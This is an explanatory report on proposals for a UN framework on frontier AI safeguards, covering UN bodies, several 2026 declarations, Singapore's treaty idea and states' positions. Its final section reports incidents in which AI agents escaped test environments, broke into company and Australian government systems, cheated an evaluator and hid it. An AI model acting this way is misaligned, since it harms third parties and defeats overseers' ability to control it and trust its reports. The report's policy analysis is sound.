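# A United Nations framework for frontier AI safeguards: the proposals, the precedents, and the positions of the United States and its allies

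## What can the United Nations do about frontier AI, and what has it done so far?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the agents built on them, which are programs that use such a model to carry out long tasks, such as writing software, with little supervision. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, develop these systems. In late 2026, several governments, the heads of some of these companies and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for international rules on frontier AI. Singapore raised the idea of a treaty, a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". The United Nations can respond only with the powers its member states set out in 1945, which were not designed for software made by private companies.

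The debate concerns three dangers: catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, listed them at a Security Council meeting in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Misuse, the most familiar, means that a person or group uses a model to do harm, for example to develop a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio told the meeting that some leading companies' systems had already acted against instructions and tried to evade detection. Concentration of power concerns who owns the technology. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports the UN panel's finding that the United States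 has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%.

AI safeguards are measures meant to keep frontier AI from causing serious harm. Costa Rica's technology minister and the head of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, together led the UN's first discussion of the subject. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026), they call for independent tests of new systems against agreed thresholds before release, publication of developers' safety protocols, and monitoring and reporting of incidents after release. Others would add limits on what a model may do and a reliable way to stop it. Testing before release would alone require much agreement, because somebody has to set the thresholds, choose the tests and get access to a model that its developer may regard as a trade secret.

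### What each UN body can do

The UN has no legislature. Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, which may discuss nearly anything, but its resolutions are recommendations except on the UN's internal affairs, such as the budget. Its power over internal affairs lets it create new bodies. It can also start treaty negotiations and open the finished treaty for signature. Any member state may propose a resolution at any time, as Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, points out in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He recalled that the United States produced the Assembly's first resolution on AI and that China followed with its own.

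The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose duties on all states without their consent. Under the Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and once the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can order sanctions or impose other obligations. It has occasionally used this power to set rules that are close to general law. Resolution 1540 of 2004 required all states to adopt laws against non-state groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a similar resolution could conceivably cover AI systems that help people build them. But such a resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The United States and China, which together have about nine tenths of the computing power in the largest computers, could therefore each block any rule meant for them.

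States also disagree about whether the Security Council should deal with AI, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington that followed the Council's debate in September 2025. The United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. Russia thought the Council's work would duplicate work elsewhere. France generally favoured the Council discussing AI but warned that it should act together with other processes. Slovenia suggested regular briefings, which would be a modest role for the Council.

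The Secretary-General can convene meetings, appoint advisers, make proposals and bring a threat to peace to the Security Council's attention, but cannot give orders to a state or a company. This has mattered less than one might expect for AI, because much of the UN's work on it began with Guterres convening people. That work therefore depends somewhat on who holds the post, and Guterres leaves it at the end of 2026. A successor could not abolish the UN's yearly AI forum on their own, since the General Assembly created it, but could give it less priority, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

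Outside the Security Council, new binding rules have to come from treaties, which bind only the states that join them. A state usually joins by signing the treaty and later ratifying it under its own constitution. The duties fall on the state, so if a treaty required tests before a model's release, each party would have to pass a law or use an existing one to make OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek run them.

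### From a declaration to an agency with inspectors

States that want to act together on frontier AI can choose among several instruments. The weakest is a declaration, which states shared intentions but creates no legal duty. Governments can agree on one in weeks, and 28 countries and the EU agreed on one at Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. A General Assembly resolution does not bind states either, but it comes from a body that includes every country, and it can assign work to UN staff or establish a committee.

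A framework convention is a binding treaty, but it begins with general matters such as aims, a duty to cooperate or report, a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. Detailed obligations come later in protocols, separate treaties that each state may join or decline. The UN climate convention of 1992 set no binding emissions target for any country, and the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 then set targets for the developed countries that ratified it. Negotiators can therefore start before they know enough to write precise rules, but a government can also join the convention and attend its conferences without ever accepting a specific limit.

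The most demanding arrangement is an international agency with inspectors. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose staff check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. (The agency also calls this system "safeguards", which is easy to confuse with safeguards for AI.) Such an agency needs a founding treaty, a budget, technical staff, a right of entry and some physical thing or record to examine. In May 2024 the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations System White Paper on AI Governance* looked at such precedents, analysing the institutional models, functions and existing international norms within the UN system that might apply to AI.

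An agreement can be legally binding without providing for checks on compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, is binding but has no inspectors. Voluntary promises can also include checks, such as opening a company's models to outside testers. A proposal for "binding rules" on frontier AI therefore leaves open whether anyone could tell if a party broke them.

### The advisory body and the Global Digital Compact

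The UN's own work has so far stayed at the weaker end of this range. Guterres set up the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to analyse the international governance of AI and recommend what to do. Its members took part in a personal capacity. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024 and represented a majority consensus; no member had to endorse every point. The body held that AI governance should be universal, serve the public interest and develop in step with the governance of data, and it hoped to turn a "patchwork of evolving initiatives" into something coherent.

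Two of the report's recommendations became institutions: a scientific panel on AI, modelled on the bodies that assess climate change and atomic radiation, and a recurring policy dialogue that would draw on the panel's expertise and work towards a multilateral framework, as CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* recounts. States took up both in the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology annexed to the Pact for the Future and adopted as a General Assembly resolution, not a treaty. They promised to create the panel and the dialogue but did not settle how either would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on those details, which lasted until the following August.

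### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), by consensus.

The first is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel). Its 40 members serve in their personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General draws up a list after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, UN employees may not serve, and no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The last rule broadens the Panel's membership, but it also limits Americans and Chinese, whose countries build most frontier systems, to four of the 40 seats between them. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. They are currently Bengio, of Canada, and Maria Ressa,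 a journalist from the Philippines.

The Panel produces one summary report a year, which the resolution requires to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members may describe a danger and weigh the evidence about a remedy, but they may not tell governments to adopt it. They work by "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the resolution does not entitle them to test models or demand information from companies. For the newest systems, they therefore depend on what developers and outside researchers have chosen to publish.

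The second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society that lasts at most two days and alternates between Geneva and New York. The resolution gives it seven subjects, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI, help for countries that lack computing power and skills, human rights, the compatibility of different countries' rules, and open-source software. The resolution does not use the word "frontier". After each meeting, two co-chairs, again one from a developed and one from a developing country, write their own summary, which states do not negotiate.

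The resolution's opening paragraph excludes military AI by limiting the resolution and the activities of both bodies to "the non-military domain". An earlier draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), described the Global Digital Compact in the same terms. Guterres and many states want rules on military AI, but they pursue them through separate processes. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes these processes, among them a group of governmental experts that discusses autonomous weapons under an existing arms treaty.

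This division of labour is workable for weapons that select their own targets. It fits frontier AI badly because the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful applications. The same model can help a hospital find a flaw in its network or help an army find it. When the resolution was new, Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) raised the question of how the two bodies would treat dual-use technology. The resolution does not specify this. A new treaty would not have to keep the exclusion, but the states that insisted on it in 2025 may well do so again.

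Funding is the other constraint. The resolution tells the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources and mandates" and invites voluntary contributions. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay want a dedicated trust fund, like the one that supports the UN's climate science panel, so that poorer governments and researchers can attend.

### What happened in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations took part. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

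The Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report there. It found that the length of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. The Panel also noted that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Tanner and colleagues report that the Panel's co-chairs nevertheless declined to recommend policies, arguing that this would politicise the evidence.

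Guterres was freer to do so, and named four priorities. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, lists them as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a transcript of the session on safe and trustworthy AI, Finlay says that on safety Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them. This request is the part of the Geneva record closest to a regime of AI safeguards. Guterres also announced a child safety pledge, a Global Fund for AI, a network for building countries' AI capacity and an initiative on environmental transparency.

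The safety session dealt largely with the technical question of how to make different countries' rules fit together. Bogantes Zamora proposed a "minimal viable interoperability" to aim at before the 2027 meeting: shared terms, comparable classes of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting, and tests that work in many languages. An engineer from the Indian company Infosys illustrated the difficulty. The company had tried to use AI to map one set of rules onto another and found that "transparency" meant an explainable model under an international technical standard, but logs and other evidence under the EU's AI Act. Two regulators could therefore agree that a system must be transparent and then check different things. In the same session, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the Dialogue as "not a top-down platform".

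The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas of emerging convergence they observed. Participants broadly agreed that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build capacity; that gaps in computing power, data and skills decide who benefits, and need investment; that human rights, and children's safety in particular, matter at every stage of a system's life; and that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone. None of these points mentions frontier systems, tests before release or loss of control. The co-chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, as quoted in Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Those three subjects cover most of what a treaty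 would have to settle.

Even on human rights, delegations agreed less than the summary suggests. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three international lawyers, compares their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay spoke of AI grounded in human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, never mentioned human rights, nor did Japan or Türkiye. The lawyers found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. They thought universal access to the technology was the only theme that could yield real commitments.

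The consultations before Geneva drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Governments would also negotiate and ratify any treaty. A convention confined to the dangers of frontier AI would address only the second concern of most governments, so its sponsors would probably have to offer something on access as well.

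The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the next Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder than their predecessors', because the 2025 resolution instructs them to hold consultations among governments and agree "common understandings on priority areas". The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether and on what terms the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Oweke, who helped secure the creation of both, told Stokel-Walker that the review could give them "more teeth" to work on norms and principles, but expected little to change at the UN in the short run.

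## What exactly has been proposed?

Between 21 September and 24 November 2026, governments, company heads and UN Secretary-General Guterres made half a dozen sets of requests for international AI safeguards. None included a draft treaty. Singapore's foreign minister raised a framework convention as one option to explore, two groups of leaders signed declarations, and an AI scientist and three company heads addressed the Security Council. Guterres asked states for a "framework" that his envoy describes as neither a treaty nor regulation. Several governments support more than one of these efforts. There is fairly broad agreement on what companies should do, but much less on who should check that they do it.

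### The call by Finland and Norway

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint declaration on 21 September, in time for the General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) carries 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Besides Norway and Finland, the countries are Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, Spain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Moldova, Australia, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. By 20 November the number of states had risen to 32, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

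The first signatories did not include any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, or Japan, India, South Korea or Brazil. Most of the signatories therefore depend on frontier models built by companies in other countries. They cannot order an American or Chinese developer to test a model before releasing it in its own country, although the EU members among them share a law on AI and a market that developers want to sell in.

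The leaders justified the call by writing that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They then made three requests, each to a different audience.

They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

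The leaders address their call for "mandatory" testing to companies. A company can promise to test its models, but only a legislature or regulator can require it to, and the leaders' request to governments does not mention passing such a law. The call also concerns testing before deployment. It might therefore not cover a developer that uses a powerful model only internally, since the developer might never deploy it in the usual sense.

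The third request is the most ambitious and the most tentative. States would only "explore" the institution, and the leaders do not say whether it would belong to the UN or merely come out of talks among UN members. To "enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or agreeing on test methods that each country applies itself. The thresholds are also left open. Suppose one were the ability to attack a power grid without human help. Somebody would have to design the test, the developer would have to run it and report the result, and states would then meet about a model that already existed. The leaders do not say what states could decide at that point.

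### What the Security Council heard

Two days later, France, which held the Council's presidency for September, convened a high-level meeting on AI and international security. It invited Bengio and the heads of three American companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. The four were guests without a vote, and their requests were only advisory.

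Xinhua reported that Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI. Licensing goes well beyond publishing a safety protocol, because a developer needs permission before it acts and an authority can refuse. The UN has no office that could issue licences, so national regulators would presumably have to issue them under rules their governments had agreed on. Bengio was probably speaking for himself about licensing, since the Scientific Panel he co-chairs is not allowed to prescribe policy.

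Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. Taken literally, this is stricter than the Finnish and Norwegian call, because it requires the evidence before a system is built. But he offered it as a principle for companies and did not say who would judge the evidence. He made more practical requests of governments, asking for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate reporting and classification of incidents, and secure channels through which governments, critical infrastructure operators and technical experts could warn one another of new vulnerabilities.

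Amodei's proposals had the clearest structure. He set out three areas for cooperation:

- narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons;
- systems of evaluation and verification with which states could assess what frontier models can do and check that others keep their commitments;
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, together with a system for notifying others of AI incidents that matter to global security.

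The ban on AI-made biological weapons is an easy place to start, partly because most states would give up nothing. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its parties to develop such weapons by any means, so a new agreement that only repeated this for AI would add little. It would add much more if it also required each state to make sure that developers on its territory prevent their models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. States would then want to know whether the others were enforcing that duty. For that they would need the tests and verification in Amodei's other two areas, so his narrow agreement would be the start of a much broader one.

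Delangue disagreed with the other two executives about openness. He concluded from a July cyberattack on his company, which involved an autonomous AI agent, that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. He saw the greatest danger in "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else, and he thought more open-source AI would reduce it. He also warned against letting frightening stories drive decisions. This warning is in some tension with the meeting's other testimony, or at least with its tone. Altman, for example, said that "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

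The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and build a global mechanism for governing AI, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). The other permanent members' positions left little prospect of a binding resolution. The United States opposed any new global governance structure, Britain said it would take the matter to the G20, and China called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. Russia's deputy ambassador accepted that humans must control what AI does but wanted each state to choose its own controls. He added that any international dialogue should be among governments and proceed by consensus.

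### Singapore's framework convention

In a speech on 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards as one option to explore, and pointed to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the IAEA as models. His prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had signed the Finnish and Norwegian call five days earlier. The convention can be read as one answer to that call's third request, since a treaty is the usual way to found an international institution.

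It is also the only proposal in the series that would clearly bind the states that joined it. It might set general duties to cooperate on testing and report incidents, and protocols would add specific obligations. A small state would have a seat and a vote at meetings of the parties.

Balakrishnan's two models, the ITU and the IAEA, are very different organisations. The ITU, which dates from 1865, coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits and develops technical standards for telecommunications. Countries mostly follow its rules because equipment that ignores them interferes with other people's equipment or fails to connect. Companies can join the ITU and work on its standards alongside governments, which would suit AI because companies develop it. The ITU does not send inspectors to look for violations, as the IAEA does. Countries accept IAEA inspectors because they want to know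 that their neighbours are not secretly making nuclear weapons.

An AI body on the ITU pattern would work well where developers benefit from doing things the same way, such as formatting incident reports, but badly where a developer gains by skipping a costly test. Those cases would require something closer to IAEA safeguards, and a government that would join the first kind of body may refuse to join the second. Referring to both models keeps the option acceptable to many states but postpones the hardest choice, which is between the two.

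Negotiators would also have to settle nearly everything else, including which models the convention covers, what its first protocol addresses, how many ratifications bring the convention into force, and whether it can take effect without the United States and China.

Türkiye has also called for a legal framework. Its foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, was among the first to sign the Finnish and Norwegian call. A "legal framework" could mean a treaty of the kind Singapore has in mind or a set of coordinated national laws.

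### The Paris Declaration

French diplomacy produced the most detailed text. Nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. The governments were those of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face, but not Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. The declaration cites the Finnish and Norwegian call as part of the groundwork, although Britain, France and Japan had not been on that call's first list. Two weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the "Paris Call for AI Security", apparently the same text.

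In the proposed agreement, governments, researchers and developers commit to setting up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They single out two kinds of risk. The first is dangerous misuse, including for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is that models act with growing autonomy or pursue the wrong aims, possibly to the point of loss of control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold test protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results.

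Developers themselves promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have fail-safe mechanisms to shut down models within their control, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise covers models that never leave the company, which a test before deployment might miss. It does not cover an open-weight model, one whose internal parameters anyone can download, once other people are running it. The developers acknowledge that users can also strip the safeguards out of such models, but say only that addressing this danger is important.

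The wording on independent evaluation is softer than in September. The Finnish and Norwegian signatories had asked for mandatory tests and sufficient access for evaluators. In Paris the developers agreed to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company could satisfy this without changing what it already does, though companies may not have signed anything stronger. Elsewhere, however, the same signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under the oversight of those authorities. The effect of this commitment depends on the country, because it requires nothing where the authorities have not set or recognised any standards.

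The Paris text also covers liability and whistleblowing, which the other proposals mostly pass over. In it, policymakers recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. They also commit to confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation. Reports from employees may be the best source of information for an outside authority that has no right to enter a laboratory.

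The signatories proposed to share information on serious incidents and early signs of harm, and to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They did not propose a treaty or a UN institution. Macron later argued that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to gain access to markets, according to a UN news service report carried by allAfrica (2026). If the EU or another large market required this by law, accepting the voluntary declaration's principles would become a condition of doing business there, without a new treaty.

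### Bridgetown and the request for a framework within a year

Macron was speaking by video to the Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026). The organisers expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. They left military AI off the agenda, as the General Assembly had in 2025, and planned no negotiated outcome.

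The meeting gave much more attention than the earlier ones to countries that do not build frontier AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, told reporters beforehand that, according to the World Bank's latest *World Development Report*, high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. Many governments also cannot test foreign models. On the eve of the summit, the Scientific Panel published a brief on the value of countries testing systems in their own languages, because models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in a language its developer hardly tested.

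The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity asks governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Published accounts of it give no sums or deadline for the investment. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

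Mottley herself wanted more. She said yes when asked whether a frontier developer should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and again when asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She said that being able to stop the service "has to be a condition of the sale". A kill switch would be useful if a model that Barbados had bought began to misbehave, but it would do little to protect the bank, since an agent can attack from a server anywhere in the world. Liability is the relevant remedy for such an attack, and it would require a court with jurisdiction over the developer or an agreement with the developer's home country.

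Guterres closed the summit by asking member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to allAfrica, it would contain common safety measures, tests and standards, a minimum level of transparency, independent scrutiny of advanced models, and support for countries in applying these. He wanted states to develop it within a year. He said countries should also be open about serious incidents and near misses so that others could learn from them. He again proposed his Global Fund for AI capacity-building to pay for some of the support.

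This framework is different from Singapore's framework convention. Three days before the summit, Gill said of the UN framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", and Global Issues quotes him explaining that countries would use it to build up their own national arrangements for AI safety. The American standards institute NIST used the same term for its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. A UN version could be similar, with agreed tests and terms that a ministry in Nairobi or Bridgetown could adopt without inventing its own.

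But a guide for national use does not obviously provide "independent oversight" of a model built in California. Speaking in the Security Council on 24 November, Guterres again asked for common baselines, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He argued that societies trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because the makers are held to account. All three industries have regulators with legal powers. In the same speech he called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. He evidently chose a weaker form for frontier AI, presumably because he thought states might accept it sooner. He has not said who the overseer would be.

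### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Legal form | Systems covered | Main duties | Who checks | Role of poorer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway, 21 September | Declaration; states to explore an institution | Frontier models | Tests before release; shared reporting of serious incidents | Independent evaluators; possibly an international institution | Access to expertise and trusted evaluation |
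| Bengio, 23 September | Licensing; international agreements | Frontier AI | Obtain a licence; report incidents | A licensing authority, unnamed | No specific role reported |
| Altman, 23 September | Common standards | Frontier AI | Show evidence of safety before building; report incidents | Unnamed | No specific role reported |
| Amodei, 23 September | Narrow agreements first, then wider standards | Frontier models; any AI used for biological weapons | No AI-made biological weapons; common tests; notice of major incidents | States, through shared evaluation and verification | Parties to the narrow agreements |
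| Singapore, 26 September | Binding framework convention, as one option | For negotiators to settle | For negotiators to settle | ITU and IAEA as models | A seat and a vote, as in other conventions |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Declaration by states and companies | Frontier models, including in training and internal use | Disclose risks; be able to shut models down; share incident reports; protect whistleblowers | National authorities and independent evaluators | Easier access to test methods and results |
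| Bridgetown Call to Action, 23 November | Call to action | AI generally | Invest in capacity | Nobody named | Recipients of investment and computing power |
| Guterres, 23 November | Framework for national use, not a treaty | Advanced models | Shared safety measures, tests and transparency | "Independent" oversight, body unnamed | Help with putting the framework into practice |

None of these proposals contains a test for which models count as frontier models. The EU's AI Act uses training compute, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A single number is easy to apply, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so over time more dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold. The Finnish and Norwegian signatories prefer capability thresholds. These measure the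 danger more directly, but nobody can be sure a model exceeds them until it has been tested.

Incident reporting has the widest support. Both declarations include it, all four of the Council's guests wanted some version of it, and Guterres would also include near misses. The proposals differ on who should receive the reports. Altman would use secure channels to share a newly found vulnerability only with people who can fix it, and Amodei would notify others only of incidents that matter to global security. Delangue would have companies share the complete record so that the wider community can learn from it, though attackers might learn from it too. A workable system would probably need both a confidential alert and a later public report. States could agree on that without first deciding whether to have a treaty, but they would still have to define an incident.

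### The timetable

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, five weeks after making his request, and his successor may take up the framework, rename it or let it lapse. Guterres made the request at a favourable time. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017. However, a member state has to put a resolution to the Assembly to turn the request into formal negotiations, and the governments behind the Finnish and Norwegian call are the obvious candidates.

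The Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027 is the first scheduled UN meeting at which governments could discuss the framework at length. In the United Nations transcript of the Geneva safety session, Costa Rica's representative asks countries to bring to it both a shared vocabulary and steps towards mutual recognition of testing, auditing and certification, so that a developer that has passed a test in one country need not repeat it in the next. The review of the Global Digital Compact follows in September, and Guterres's year ends in late November. Britain holds the G20 presidency during the same months. Norway has a smaller platform as chair of Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, and its digital minister has said that frontier AI safety will be the main focus, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

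A year is short by UN standards. States took eleven months to agree on the details of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, neither of which can impose obligations. A voluntary framework might be feasible in that time, because no parliament would have to ratify it and governments could start from the Paris text or existing national guides. A convention would take longer. The General Assembly opened negotiations on the climate convention in December 1990, and states adopted the text in May 1992, a pace diplomats regard as quick. The convention entered into force in March 1994. The UN's convention against cybercrime, which is closer in subject to AI, took five years from the Assembly's decision to negotiate in December 2019 to the adoption of a text in December 2024.

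## What are the arguments for and against a UN framework?

Supporters of a UN framework argue that harm from frontier AI crosses borders, that states racing to develop it will not hold back alone, that companies should not set their own rules, and that countries without frontier models should have a say in the risks they bear. Opponents answer that the UN is slow, that its agreements tend to be weak, and that smaller groups of countries do better. The case for the UN is strongest for sharing information about AI incidents, because every country is exposed to them and no country sees all of them. The case is much weaker for slowing down the leading developers, because that depends mainly on the United States and China.

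### The incidents of 2026

Both sides cite a few events from that summer. Between May and July, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. OpenAI first treated the break-in as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company later traced it to misalignment, meaning its models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not intend. An internal research model was mainly responsible, so a rule that only required tests before release might not have covered it.

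On 23 September, the day the Security Council discussed AI, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website without authorisation in June. The agent reached public and non-public files on the site, which publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Albanese said investigators do not believe the agent reached personal information but are still looking into it (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records and said it had told Australian officials after discovering the activity (Compton, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*, 2026). Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to do so (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

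Anthropic was involved as well as OpenAI. On 30 July, it reported three incidents in which its model got onto the internet from a partner's test environment and compromised the systems of three organisations, according to the law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the Hugging Face incident on 21 September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, quotes the Panel's co-chair, Bengio, as saying that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three had now come together in a real system. The Panel's first explanation, however, is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern is that current training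 methods may give agents aims of their own and lead them to break safety instructions deliberately and hide what they do. If so, better security might work today but fail against a more capable agent that can plan around it.

The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability, but it declined to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. It offered practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and made no recommendations.

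### Harm that crosses borders

The Australian case is the clearest example of cross-border harm, since an American company's agent entered another government's system. According to Xinhua, Bengio told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain such risks. Maria Ressa, the Panel's other co-chair, told UN News (2026) that the technology needs a multilateral solution and that the UN is the body that could provide one, but she asked whether its member states would act.

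Harm can also spread between institutions that depend on the same technology. Bogantes Zamora and Finlay cite a warning to the G20's finance ministers from Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, a group of financial authorities. Bailey said that AI posed a new threat to an already shaky financial system. So many institutions rely on the same few models and cloud providers that one exploited weakness can spread quickly.

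The best reply is that harm abroad does not always need a world body, because the developer's home country can act. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries into the Hugging Face incident by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and the attorneys general of four individual states. These authorities can demand documents and go to court, which the Scientific Panel cannot do.

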